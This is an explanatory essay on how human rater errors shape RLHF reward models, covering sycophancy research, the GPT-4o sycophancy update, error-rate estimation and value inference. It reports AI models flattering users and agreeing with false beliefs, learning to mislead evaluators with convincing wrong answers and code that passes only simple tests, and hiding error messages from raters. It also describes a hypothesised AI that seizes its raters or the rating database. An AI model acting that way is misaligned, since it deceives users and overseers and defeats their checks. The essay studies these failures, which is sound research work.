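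Suppose ten people rate a prompt, and six call it harmless and four call it harmful. A developer then removes the five least consistent raters, four who called it harmless and one who called it harmful. Three of the remaining five call it harmful, so the majority verdict changes. If the four removed raters who called it harmless were guessing, the new verdict is probably better. If they sincerely thought the prompt was harmless, the developer has removed a real view and wrongly believes the data is cleaner.

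A limit in the scale may explain part of the link between leniency and inconsistency. Someone who gives nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 can't produce a 15-point gap, however carelessly they read, while someone who uses the whole scale can easily produce one even after thinking hard. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency across themes for this part of the study, but any measure based on large differences would tend to make people who score everything high look consistent. Removing people at random would also reverse some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not account for all of the 18.6%.

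Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain these raters' inconsistencies, which remained among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and subject of the prompts. Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little of the difference between them. This makes filtering less likely to exclude one recognisable group, but people who share no obvious trait can still share a lenient view of harm. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

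Consistency tests also miss raters who understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give the same answer the same score every time, and the reward model would learn a mixture of the two meanings. Detecting the difference requires asking raters how they interpreted the word.

A developer could learn more by repeating a few items for every rater, which Ghafouri and colleagues suggest as a cheap check, and then giving the people whose scores changed more time to reconsider. If they settle on "harmful", their earlier leniency was probably an error. If they still call the prompt harmless and can explain why, a developer who wants the ratings to represent the public has no good reason to exclude those raters. The developer could also avoid removing anyone by estimating each rater's errors statistically.

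### Whether distress changes ratings

Some raters spend part of their working day on violent or abusive material. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 62% of workers said their employer offered no mental health support. A Telus worker described watching videos of people dying and animals being tortured, and thought that opting out might leave them with no tasks.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that this kind of strain could affect which chatbot answers people prefer. A distressed rater might, for example, give more credit to an answer that offers immediate emotional reassurance. The paper presents no measurements of raters to support this hypothesis. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and much less comes from people who compare ordinary chatbot answers. The two groups overlap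 if a contractor moves workers between the tasks, but how often this happens is not public.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk adapt the Bradley-Terry model so that an answer's score also depends on the rater's state. The data then contain an average over all the states that raters were in:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ P(state) × P(A preferred to B | state), summed over raters' states

Suppose rested raters are evenly divided between a soothing answer and a practical one, while distressed raters choose the soothing one 70% of the time. If distressed raters supply 40% of the ratings, the soothing answer wins 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58% of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to these choices would score the soothing answer about 0.32 points higher. If distress instead made some raters favour soothing answers and others lose patience with them, the two effects could cancel out.

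Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest auditing publicly available chatbots for an unusually intense style of emotional validation. An audit could show whether the style exists, but not where it came from. It might come from example answers, from contented raters who like sympathy, or from a company's decision to make its chatbot friendly.

A contractor could test this directly by randomly assigning workers to compare chatbot answers either before or after a session of moderating violent content, with both groups judging the same pairs. If those who rated after moderating chose soothing answers more often, the session had changed their ratings. Including some pairs that each worker had already judged on a quiet day would help separate the effect of distress from lasting differences in taste. A third group that rated the pairs after an equally long but harmless task would show whether ordinary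 tiredness could explain the change.

Existing datasets rarely record a rater's workload, breaks or earlier tasks, so researchers can't use them to study how these affect ratings. Some don't even identify which ratings came from the same person. Contractors that time every task and assign the next one probably already have much of this information.

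## How training amplifies raters' preference for agreement

A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in a chatbot, because the last step of RLHF keeps pushing the chatbot towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers have studied this effect most closely in sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when it would be more accurate or sensible not to. If a user thinks that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, a sycophantic chatbot will agree.

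### What raters preferred in Anthropic's data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five chatbots they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

Developers had trained all five models with human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in raters' choices. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and writing quality. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being picked if the two answers were otherwise equal.

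Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, although an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. All these effects were small, and no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%.

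The analysis also counted agreement with a user's beliefs whether they were true or false, but a rater who likes an answer that agrees with a well-informed user is not rewarding sycophancy.

### When raters chose the agreeable falsehood

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They had a model write answers that agreed with the user and kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts at each, so these answers were unusually persuasive. They compared the agreeing answers with two kinds of truthful answer, a bare correction and a correction with an explanation.

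The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a false answer that agreed with the user's misconception higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the false answer. But for the hardest misconceptions, the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the reward model still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

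Five crowdworkers also compared each falsehood with a correction that included an explanation. They tended to choose the truth, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They could not look anything up and had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes probably came from finding the falsehood convincing, not from wanting to hear their own opinion repeated. The researchers warn that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true.

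Optimizing for the reward model's score had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 responses to a prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, the model was less likely to accept a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat mistakes about poems' authors, and its feedback on an argument depended more on whether the user had said they liked it. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

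### Agreement with people who are right

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) separates agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. The researchers had a language model read comparisons from three public datasets, judge whether each user's claim was valid, and grade how far each answer agreed with it. In tests, the model's verdicts on whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched those of human reviewers about 92% of the time.

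The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment collected choices from annotators in five countries.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
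| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In many comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. Among the rest, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that raters like flattery, because much of the preference was for agreeing with people who were right. Chatbot Arena fits this conclusion poorly, since its voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims.

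But if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model trained on it may learn to favour agreement even when a user is wrong, just as other reward models may have learned to favour jargon. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training a model on the data.

### How optimization multiplies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training turns a preference in the ratings into more sycophancy. Given RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the initial model, ideal training changes the probability of each answer to a prompt as follows:

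new probability = old probability × e^(pressure × reward) / average of e^(pressure × reward)

The pressure is high when the penalty for drifting is low. The term e^(pressure × reward) acts as a weight, so answers with above-average weights become more common and the others become rarer. It follows that

change in the share of agreeing answers = covariance(agreement, weight) / average weight

Agreement with a false belief rises when the covariance is positive, which happens exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than answers that correct the user. It falls when corrections have the higher average weight.

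Suppose a user states a false belief, and 30% of the initial model's answers agree with it. Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time, and answers of the same kind all have the same reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing answers then lead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If corrections have a reward of 0, their weight is always 1. At a pressure of 1, agreeing answers have a weight of 1.5, so the calculation is

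average weight = 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15

new share that agrees = 0.3 × 1.5 / 1.15 ≈ 39%

The table continues this to higher pressures. The last column shows what happens if raters instead prefer the correction 60% of the time.

| Pressure | Weight of an agreeing answer | Share that agrees, raters 60–40 for agreement | Share that agrees, raters 60–40 for correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
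| 1 | 1.5 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 96% | Under 1% |

Raters still choose the correction 40% of the time, but at a pressure of 10 the model gives it only 4% of the time. Even a much weaker preference of 56 to 44, about the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any feature, would make the model agree 83% of the time at the same pressure. By the same formula, training would also amplify raters' taste for structure or an assertive tone. Unlike the feedback loop in police patrols, this process can work from a single fixed set of ratings, with no new records.

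The effect also depends on how often the initial model agrees with the false belief. Shapira and colleagues point out that if it almost never does, there is little to amplify. This is true at low pressure, where a 1% share of agreeing answers would rise only to 1.5%, but at a pressure of 10 the same share would rise to 37%.

These figures assume that the reward model has unlimited data and that training finds the best solution. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and the pressure depends on the scale of the rewards, so a pressure of 10 doesn't correspond to any particular number of training steps.

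### Why winning most comparisons is not enough

In the example, every agreeing answer had the same reward. In practice some are much better than others, so Shapira and colleagues needed a way to summarise raters' bias across many different answers. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can reveal which kind raters favour. The researchers take these mixed pairs and average the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins:

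mixed-pair bias = average of ln(P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins))

If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this number equals the gap between the average rewards of the two kinds of answer. When it is positive, a small amount of training increases agreement.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative score. Suppose 90% of them beat corrections by 60 to 40, while the other 10% are so absurd that they lose by 99 to 1. Agreeing answers win 54% of the comparisons overall. But a 60–40 win has log-odds of only +0.41, whereas a 99–1 loss has log-odds of −4.60. The average is

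0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09

A little training would therefore reduce agreement, mainly by removing the absurd answers. Once those are rare, agreement rises again because the other agreeing answers continue to gain. In this example, agreement exceeds its initial level at a pressure of about 0.1 and rises from 30% to 37% at a pressure of 1. A developer who relied on the mixed-pair bias alone would expect agreement to fall. The researchers derived the rule for weak pressure and note that under stronger pressure a few answers with extreme rewards can reverse the direction.

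Raters' choices may also not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive bias still implies a higher average reward for agreement if the bias is large enough compared with the model's errors. If the bias is small and the errors are large, the reward can favour correction even though the raters favoured agreement.

### Testing the prediction

The researchers then measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They used questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the chatbot's first reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Three publicly available reward models scored every answer. The answers that supported the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

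So on most prompts the reward favoured correction, and training should have made the model less sycophantic there. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some forms of sycophancy rise and others fall.

The 30–40% figure is only a rough measure of bias towards agreement. To get agreeing answers, the researchers told the model not to admit that the user might be wrong, which may have made those answers sound more confident or encouraging. They did not control for style, so some of the difference in scores may reflect tone. At least one prompt, which asked for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggested blue, contained no false belief. The three reward models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and companies may use much larger ones.

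Shapira and colleagues tested whether the tilt predicted behaviour by using best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. This can amplify a preference faster than training does, because it depends only on which answer scores highest, not by how much. If 30% of answers agree with the user and all of these score slightly above the corrections, the selected answer agrees whenever at least one of the N does. The chance is 1 − 0.7^N, which is 76% for four answers and 97% for ten.

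As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. This result was partly built in, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to pick the answers. But they measured the tilt on one model's answers and selected from another's, so the test does show that the tilt carries over between models. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before, which fits the theory but does not isolate the cause.

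### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common than it was in the initial model. In the 60–40 example, it would be 0.41 points, which cancels the agreeing answers' advantage in reward and leaves their share at 30%. The researchers prove that, of all the ways to prevent that increase, their penalty changes the result of ordinary RLHF the least.

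They did not train a model with it. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Nobody has yet shown that the smaller, calculated penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

The method needs a reliable detector of agreement. This is hard to build because people often imply their beliefs instead of stating them, and an answer can endorse a belief by leaving out the objections. The model could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training. If the detector recognised only phrases such as "you're right", the model could learn to agree in other words.

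The penalty also applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer has to know which beliefs are false. That is feasible for arithmetic or well-known facts, but the developer could then reward correct answers instead. The penalty is most needed on questions whose answers are hard to check, which is also what makes it hardest to apply to them. In the example, 30% of the answers would still confirm a false belief.

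### Raters who write their own prompts

Raters may favour agreement because they think a supportive answer is kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake and so the agreeing answer looks correct to them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the rater wrote the prompt, because the rater then holds whatever belief the prompt sincerely expresses. If so, having the answers judged by people who didn't write the prompts should produce a less sycophantic reward model.

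The conjecture remains untested. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and they strongly favoured agreement on invalid moral claims, but their overall preference for agreement was slightly weaker than that of the HH-RLHF crowdworkers. The datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and models, so comparing them can't show whether the conjecture is right. A direct test would have people write prompts, then have both the writers and randomly chosen strangers rate the same answers. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment with misconceptions, all the raters were strangers. If the conjecture is right, people who held those misconceptions would have chosen the falsehoods more often.

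### The GPT-4o update

Ordinary chatbot users rate answers to their own prompts when they click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In April 2025 these clicks played a part in a widely noticed failure. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

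OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the clicks probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

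A modest change in how a developer weights two signals can reverse the direction of training. Suppose corrections score 0.5 points higher than agreeing answers on the main signal, but agreeing answers score 1 point higher on clicks. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, corrections lead by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points. If its weight falls to 60%, agreeing answers lead by 0.1. For a model that initially agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, training at a pressure of 5 would reduce agreement to 14% in the first case and increase it to 41% in the second. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

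OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It had also given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users' response was positive.

The trial with users was a poor check on this error. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and by which answers people prefer, so a preference for agreement would improve a more agreeable model's trial results as well as its reward. Testing a model on held-back labels from the people who labelled its training data has the same weakness.

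OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy. It did not report results from removing the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy of the first statement on OpenAI's community forum, says more broadly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode is good evidence that users' approval can fail to reveal sycophancy, but weaker evidence that it caused the sycophancy.

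OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking its release, even when trial users like the model.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

An answer can also win approval by seeming correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model better at seeming correct. They used two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs.

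The researchers trained the first model in two ways, one using a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other using a reward model based on choices from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings for programming. Because they had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, they instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available.

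They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who could program, to judge answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgments. The last two columns of the table cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

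| Task and reward | Rise in approval of answers | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simulated ratings | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, so the additional answers people approved were mostly wrong. In the first reading experiment, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing at random between two options.

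Carelessness does not seem to explain this. The readers used their full three minutes with both the untrained and the trained model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers. Training made the answers harder to fault. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's clearer attempt passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

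When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The programming result is weaker because it rests on ten evaluators and a simulated reward, and the increase in the evaluators' errors was barely statistically significant. Larger models might gain more real accuracy from the same training. But raters who work against a timer face much the same conditions as these evaluators, and a developer who collected new ratings from them would see approval rise and might conclude that the model had improved.

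### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured sycophancy directly in 14 models. They generated 3,298 messages from fictional users, each designed to get a model to agree with a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. A model failed if it agreed with a claim it should have challenged or qualified.

Failure rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near the low end. On average, the models gave in 34.2% of the time to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% for users who invited criticism.

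Many chatbots now store information about their users, so the researchers tested the effect of showing a model a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message. The profile raised the failure rate in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Putting a long stretch of unrelated mathematics and science between the user's profile and the message reduced the average increase to 2.4 points.

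The profile affects models without any further training, so raters' choices can't be the immediate cause. Earlier training may still have made some models more sensitive to the profile. Sycophancy varies widely between models, which shows that heavy sycophancy is avoidable but not which training methods avoid it.

These rates do not measure how often the models are sycophantic in everyday use, because the messages were designed to elicit agreement and the fictional users expressed their views more plainly than most people do. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers and was also one of the models tested. The newest models in the study were Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three companies have since released newer ones. The test counts only unwarranted agreement and included no claims that a model should simply have confirmed, so a chatbot that contradicted every user would have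 scored perfectly.

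## Whether a learner can separate values from recording errors

A penalty on agreement works only if the developer already knows that agreeing with a false belief is a mistake. Developers would have an easier job if a model could tell from raters' choices alone which choices reflect what people value and which are errors.

Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 70% of the time. They may value length, or they may value accuracy but have no time to check it, and so take length as a sign of it. Both explanations predict the same 70%, so a million more comparisons of the same kind would not favour either. But a chatbot with a correct one-sentence answer should pad it only if raters value length. If they value accuracy, padding would just exploit their lack of time to check.

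Standard RLHF gives the longer answer a higher score whichever of these explanations is correct, so further training rewards length as if raters valued it for its own sake.

### Inferring goals from unlimited data

In 2015 Paul Christiano, who later helped to develop RLHF, described a version of this problem without the practical obstacles. The learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and thought it was still wide open.

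A perfect predictor of someone's behaviour can only imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the learner needs a model of their errors, which determines which behaviour to copy and which to drop. Researchers had mostly used very simple error models, such as random noise around the best choice. Christiano thought these were good enough for narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city or running a company. More accurate predictions wouldn't help, because accuracy measures how well a model matches behaviour, not how well it separates good decisions from bad ones. Christiano also doubted that there is always a clear answer to what a "perfect" human would do.

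### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave a mathematical version of this argument. They split a person into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is the process that turns wants into actions, with all its biases. The learner sees only the result:

planner(reward) = behaviour

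"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. Raters' preference for longer answers, for example, can therefore be explained by many different rewards, each paired with a suitable planner.

| What raters value | How they choose | What a chatbot should do |
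|---|---|---|
| Length | They pick the answer they like more, with occasional slips | Write more |
| Accuracy | They take length as a sign of it when hurried | Be accurate at any length |
| Brevity | They usually pick the answer they like less | Write less |
| Nothing | Habit makes them pick the longer answer 70% of the time | Anything |

All four fit the data perfectly. The learner has no safe option either, because whatever it does, it can't rule out a reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

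When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue that this preference isn't enough to infer the true reward.

One reason is that every explanation has an opposite that is about as simple. Negating both the reward and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the program. For example, people who want length and pursue it behave exactly like people who hate length and pursue what they hate.

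Empty explanations are also very simple. A program that describes a planner and a reward also describes the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward produces it. So describing the behaviour takes hardly more code than describing the pair. A few more lines then turn the behaviour into an explanation such as "these people want nothing and just act this way" or "these people want to do exactly what they do". It follows that

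length of an empty explanation ≤ length of any sensible explanation + a small constant

Sensible explanations are probably longer, because they have to include facts about people's biases. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates wants from errors has to specify the size of every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are longer, but they don't prove it. Their result also assumes a programming language in which operations like adding a minus sign are short, because someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character.

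They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people value or what counts as rational that it can't get from observation. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

Some of these assumptions are much easier to accept than others. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that raters usually pick what they like, which rules out the explanation based on brevity. Working out whether raters value length itself or use it as a shortcut for judging accuracy requires a stronger assumption. A developer could give raters an hour for each comparison instead of a few minutes. If they stopped preferring longer answers, they had probably been using length as a shortcut. But this assumes that unhurried choices are closer to what people value, which seems right for factual questions but is less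 obvious for jokes, where the first reaction may be the better guide.

Asking raters why they chose an answer doesn't avoid the problem, because their explanations are also behaviour that the learner has to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

### Yudkowsky's claim and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew a much darker conclusion in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues in point 20 that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts the errors and gives high scores to whatever people would wrongly approve. He concludes that an AI that perfectly learned and maximised the ratings would kill the raters.

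Models can learn regular errors in their training labels, as models trained on ImageNet did. The claim that this would be lethal needs further argument, and critics have focused on that claim.

In the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a sceptic asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be catastrophic rather than just a bit worse. A defender of Yudkowsky's view replies that small errors are fine if the model is roughly right everywhere. The danger comes from a model that is right about ordinary actions but wildly wrong about a few unusual ones, because a powerful AI would find those few. The AI might lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button, or take over the rating software and fill its database with approvals.

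The sceptic points out that raters would severely penalise such actions in training, which should teach the AI not to violate people's bodies. The defender replies that the AI could instead learn to avoid whatever the real raters will mark down. In a simulated test, the real raters are outside the simulation and can penalise the AI for seizing the simulated ones. After its release, it could seize the real raters, leaving nobody to mark it down. The sceptic suggests that simpler aversions might form early in training, before the AI understands the rating process. But the AI might then raise its ratings by the next most effective method that nobody had thought to penalise.

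The defender also notes that point 20 describes only what would happen if an AI tried to maximise its ratings, and that training on ratings might produce an AI that pursues something else.

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), and accepted part of this argument. He thinks there is probably no reward that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily intelligent AI maximise as hard as it could. But he expects developers to keep training AI as its capabilities gradually increase, and doubts they will face a sudden jump from weak systems to very powerful ones. He is most hopeful about rewards that become smarter alongside the AI. He also argues that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it.

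Christiano states most of these disagreements without arguing for them, and the evidence on checking is mixed. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people with three or ten minutes per answer approved more of the model's wrong answers after RLHF than before. They might have caught these errors with more time or better tools. The dispute is largely about whether checking can keep improving as fast as AI systems' ability to get past it, and experiments on small models can't settle that.

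### Estimating error rates from overlapping records

Weaker assumptions are enough to correct some errors. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each recorder's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. The method requires several people to judge the same cases, and it assumes that, among cases with the same true answer, one person's mistakes are independent of another's.

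Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal answer a yes/no question about the same images, and each is equally likely to be wrong whether the true answer is yes or no. Ann and Ben agree on 74% of the images, Ann and Cal on 66%, and Ben and Cal on 62%. Define a person's skill as twice their accuracy minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. If their mistakes are independent, then for any two of them

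2 × agreement − 1 = one person's skill × the other's skill

This gives 0.48 for Ann and Ben, 0.32 for Ann and Cal, and 0.24 for Ben and Cal. Combining the three,

Ann's skill² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So Ann's skill is 0.8, which means she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Cal, so a developer can give Ann's answers more weight. Dawid and Skene's full method also handles questions with more than two answers and people who make one kind of mistake more often than another. It starts with a rough guess at the true answers, uses the guess to estimate each person's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

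But 0.64 has another square root, −0.8. The agreement rates would be the same if Ann were right 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Cal 30%, and every true answer were the opposite of what the developer thought. This is the problem of the two minus signs again. The developer can solve it by assuming that the annotators are usually right.

Errors that everyone shares are harder to deal with because they violate the assumption that annotators make mistakes independently. If every annotator follows the mistaken guideline about half-hidden dogs, the method scores them all as perfect. Likewise, if hurried raters all take length as a sign of accuracy, their agreement will make them look reliable.

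### When the model of the rater is wrong

A developer can also give the learner a model of a particular kind of human error, instead of estimating error rates. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this in *Human irrationality*, using simulated people with several kinds of irrationality. The learner inferred their goals much less accurately when it used the standard assumption, that people choose well apart from random noise, than when it had a correct model of their irrationality. One simulated person planned only a few steps ahead, so he went to a nearby reward without noticing another further away. A learner that assumed random noise would conclude that the nearby reward could not be much worse than the distant one. A reward model could make a similar mistake with a rater who reads only the first paragraph of each answer.

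Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the model of the person needs to be. They found that, in the worst case, a small bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. The Bradley-Terry formula suggests how this might happen. If an answer wins 99.9% of comparisons, its inferred reward is 6.9 points higher than the other answer's, and if it wins 99.99%, the gap is 9.2 points. A change of less than a tenth of a percentage point in raters' choices therefore widens the gap by a third.

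The same researchers found that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Halving the error in the model would then halve the limit on the error in the reward. This gives developers a reason to improve their models of raters, but to do so they still need evidence other than the raters' choices, such as experiments on how people read.

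One useful piece of outside information is what the rater could see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) considers an AI agent that installs a graphics driver while a rater reads the output. The agent can hide error messages, so if the rater sees no output, either the installation worked or the agent hid a failure.

Suppose a rater values a successful installation at 10 points and a failed one at 0, and thinks there is a 20% chance that a blank screen conceals a failure. The rater then values the blank screen at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points, and a visible error message at 0. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it would give a concealed failure 8 points and train the agent to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". They also describe "overjustification", in which the agent goes to unnecessary trouble to show that it has done well.

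A learner that knows what the rater saw and believed can treat the 8 points as an average:

0.8 × value of success + 0.2 × value of a concealed failure = 8

This equation alone doesn't determine the two values, since 10 and 0 fit, but so do 8 and 8. If the learner also assumes that a concealed failure is as bad as a visible one, it correctly values success at 10. So the method can correct errors that come from a limited view, even errors every rater makes, but only if the developer knows the raters' beliefs. Lang and colleagues specified those beliefs in their simulations, but a developer would have to estimate them for real raters.

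### Correcting for each rater's scale

Two papers from 2026 try to correct raters' judgments in RLHF. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts from the fact that people use rating scales differently. Raj leaves the reward model as it is and fits a line for each rater:

rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset

A line based on a handful of ratings is unreliable, so Raj blends it with the average for all raters, using the weight

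weight on the rater's own line = variation between raters / (variation between raters + uncertainty about this rater)

Suppose the average offset is 60 and the estimate from one person's ratings is 80. If the variation between raters and the uncertainty about this person are both 100, the person's own estimate gets a weight of 0.5 and the blended offset is 70. With ten times as many ratings, the uncertainty falls to about 10, the weight rises to 0.91 and the blended offset becomes 78.

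Raj tested this on 1,394 people in PRISM, the dataset in which some raters gave the same answer very different scores. With a single line for everyone, the typical error in predicting a person's held-back scores was 25.5 points. Separate lines reduced it to 23.7 and blending reduced it to 23.3, a total improvement of 8.58%. On PluriHarms the improvement was 9.66%. But on another dataset, the method made predictions worse for two of three reward models built on Llama-type models.

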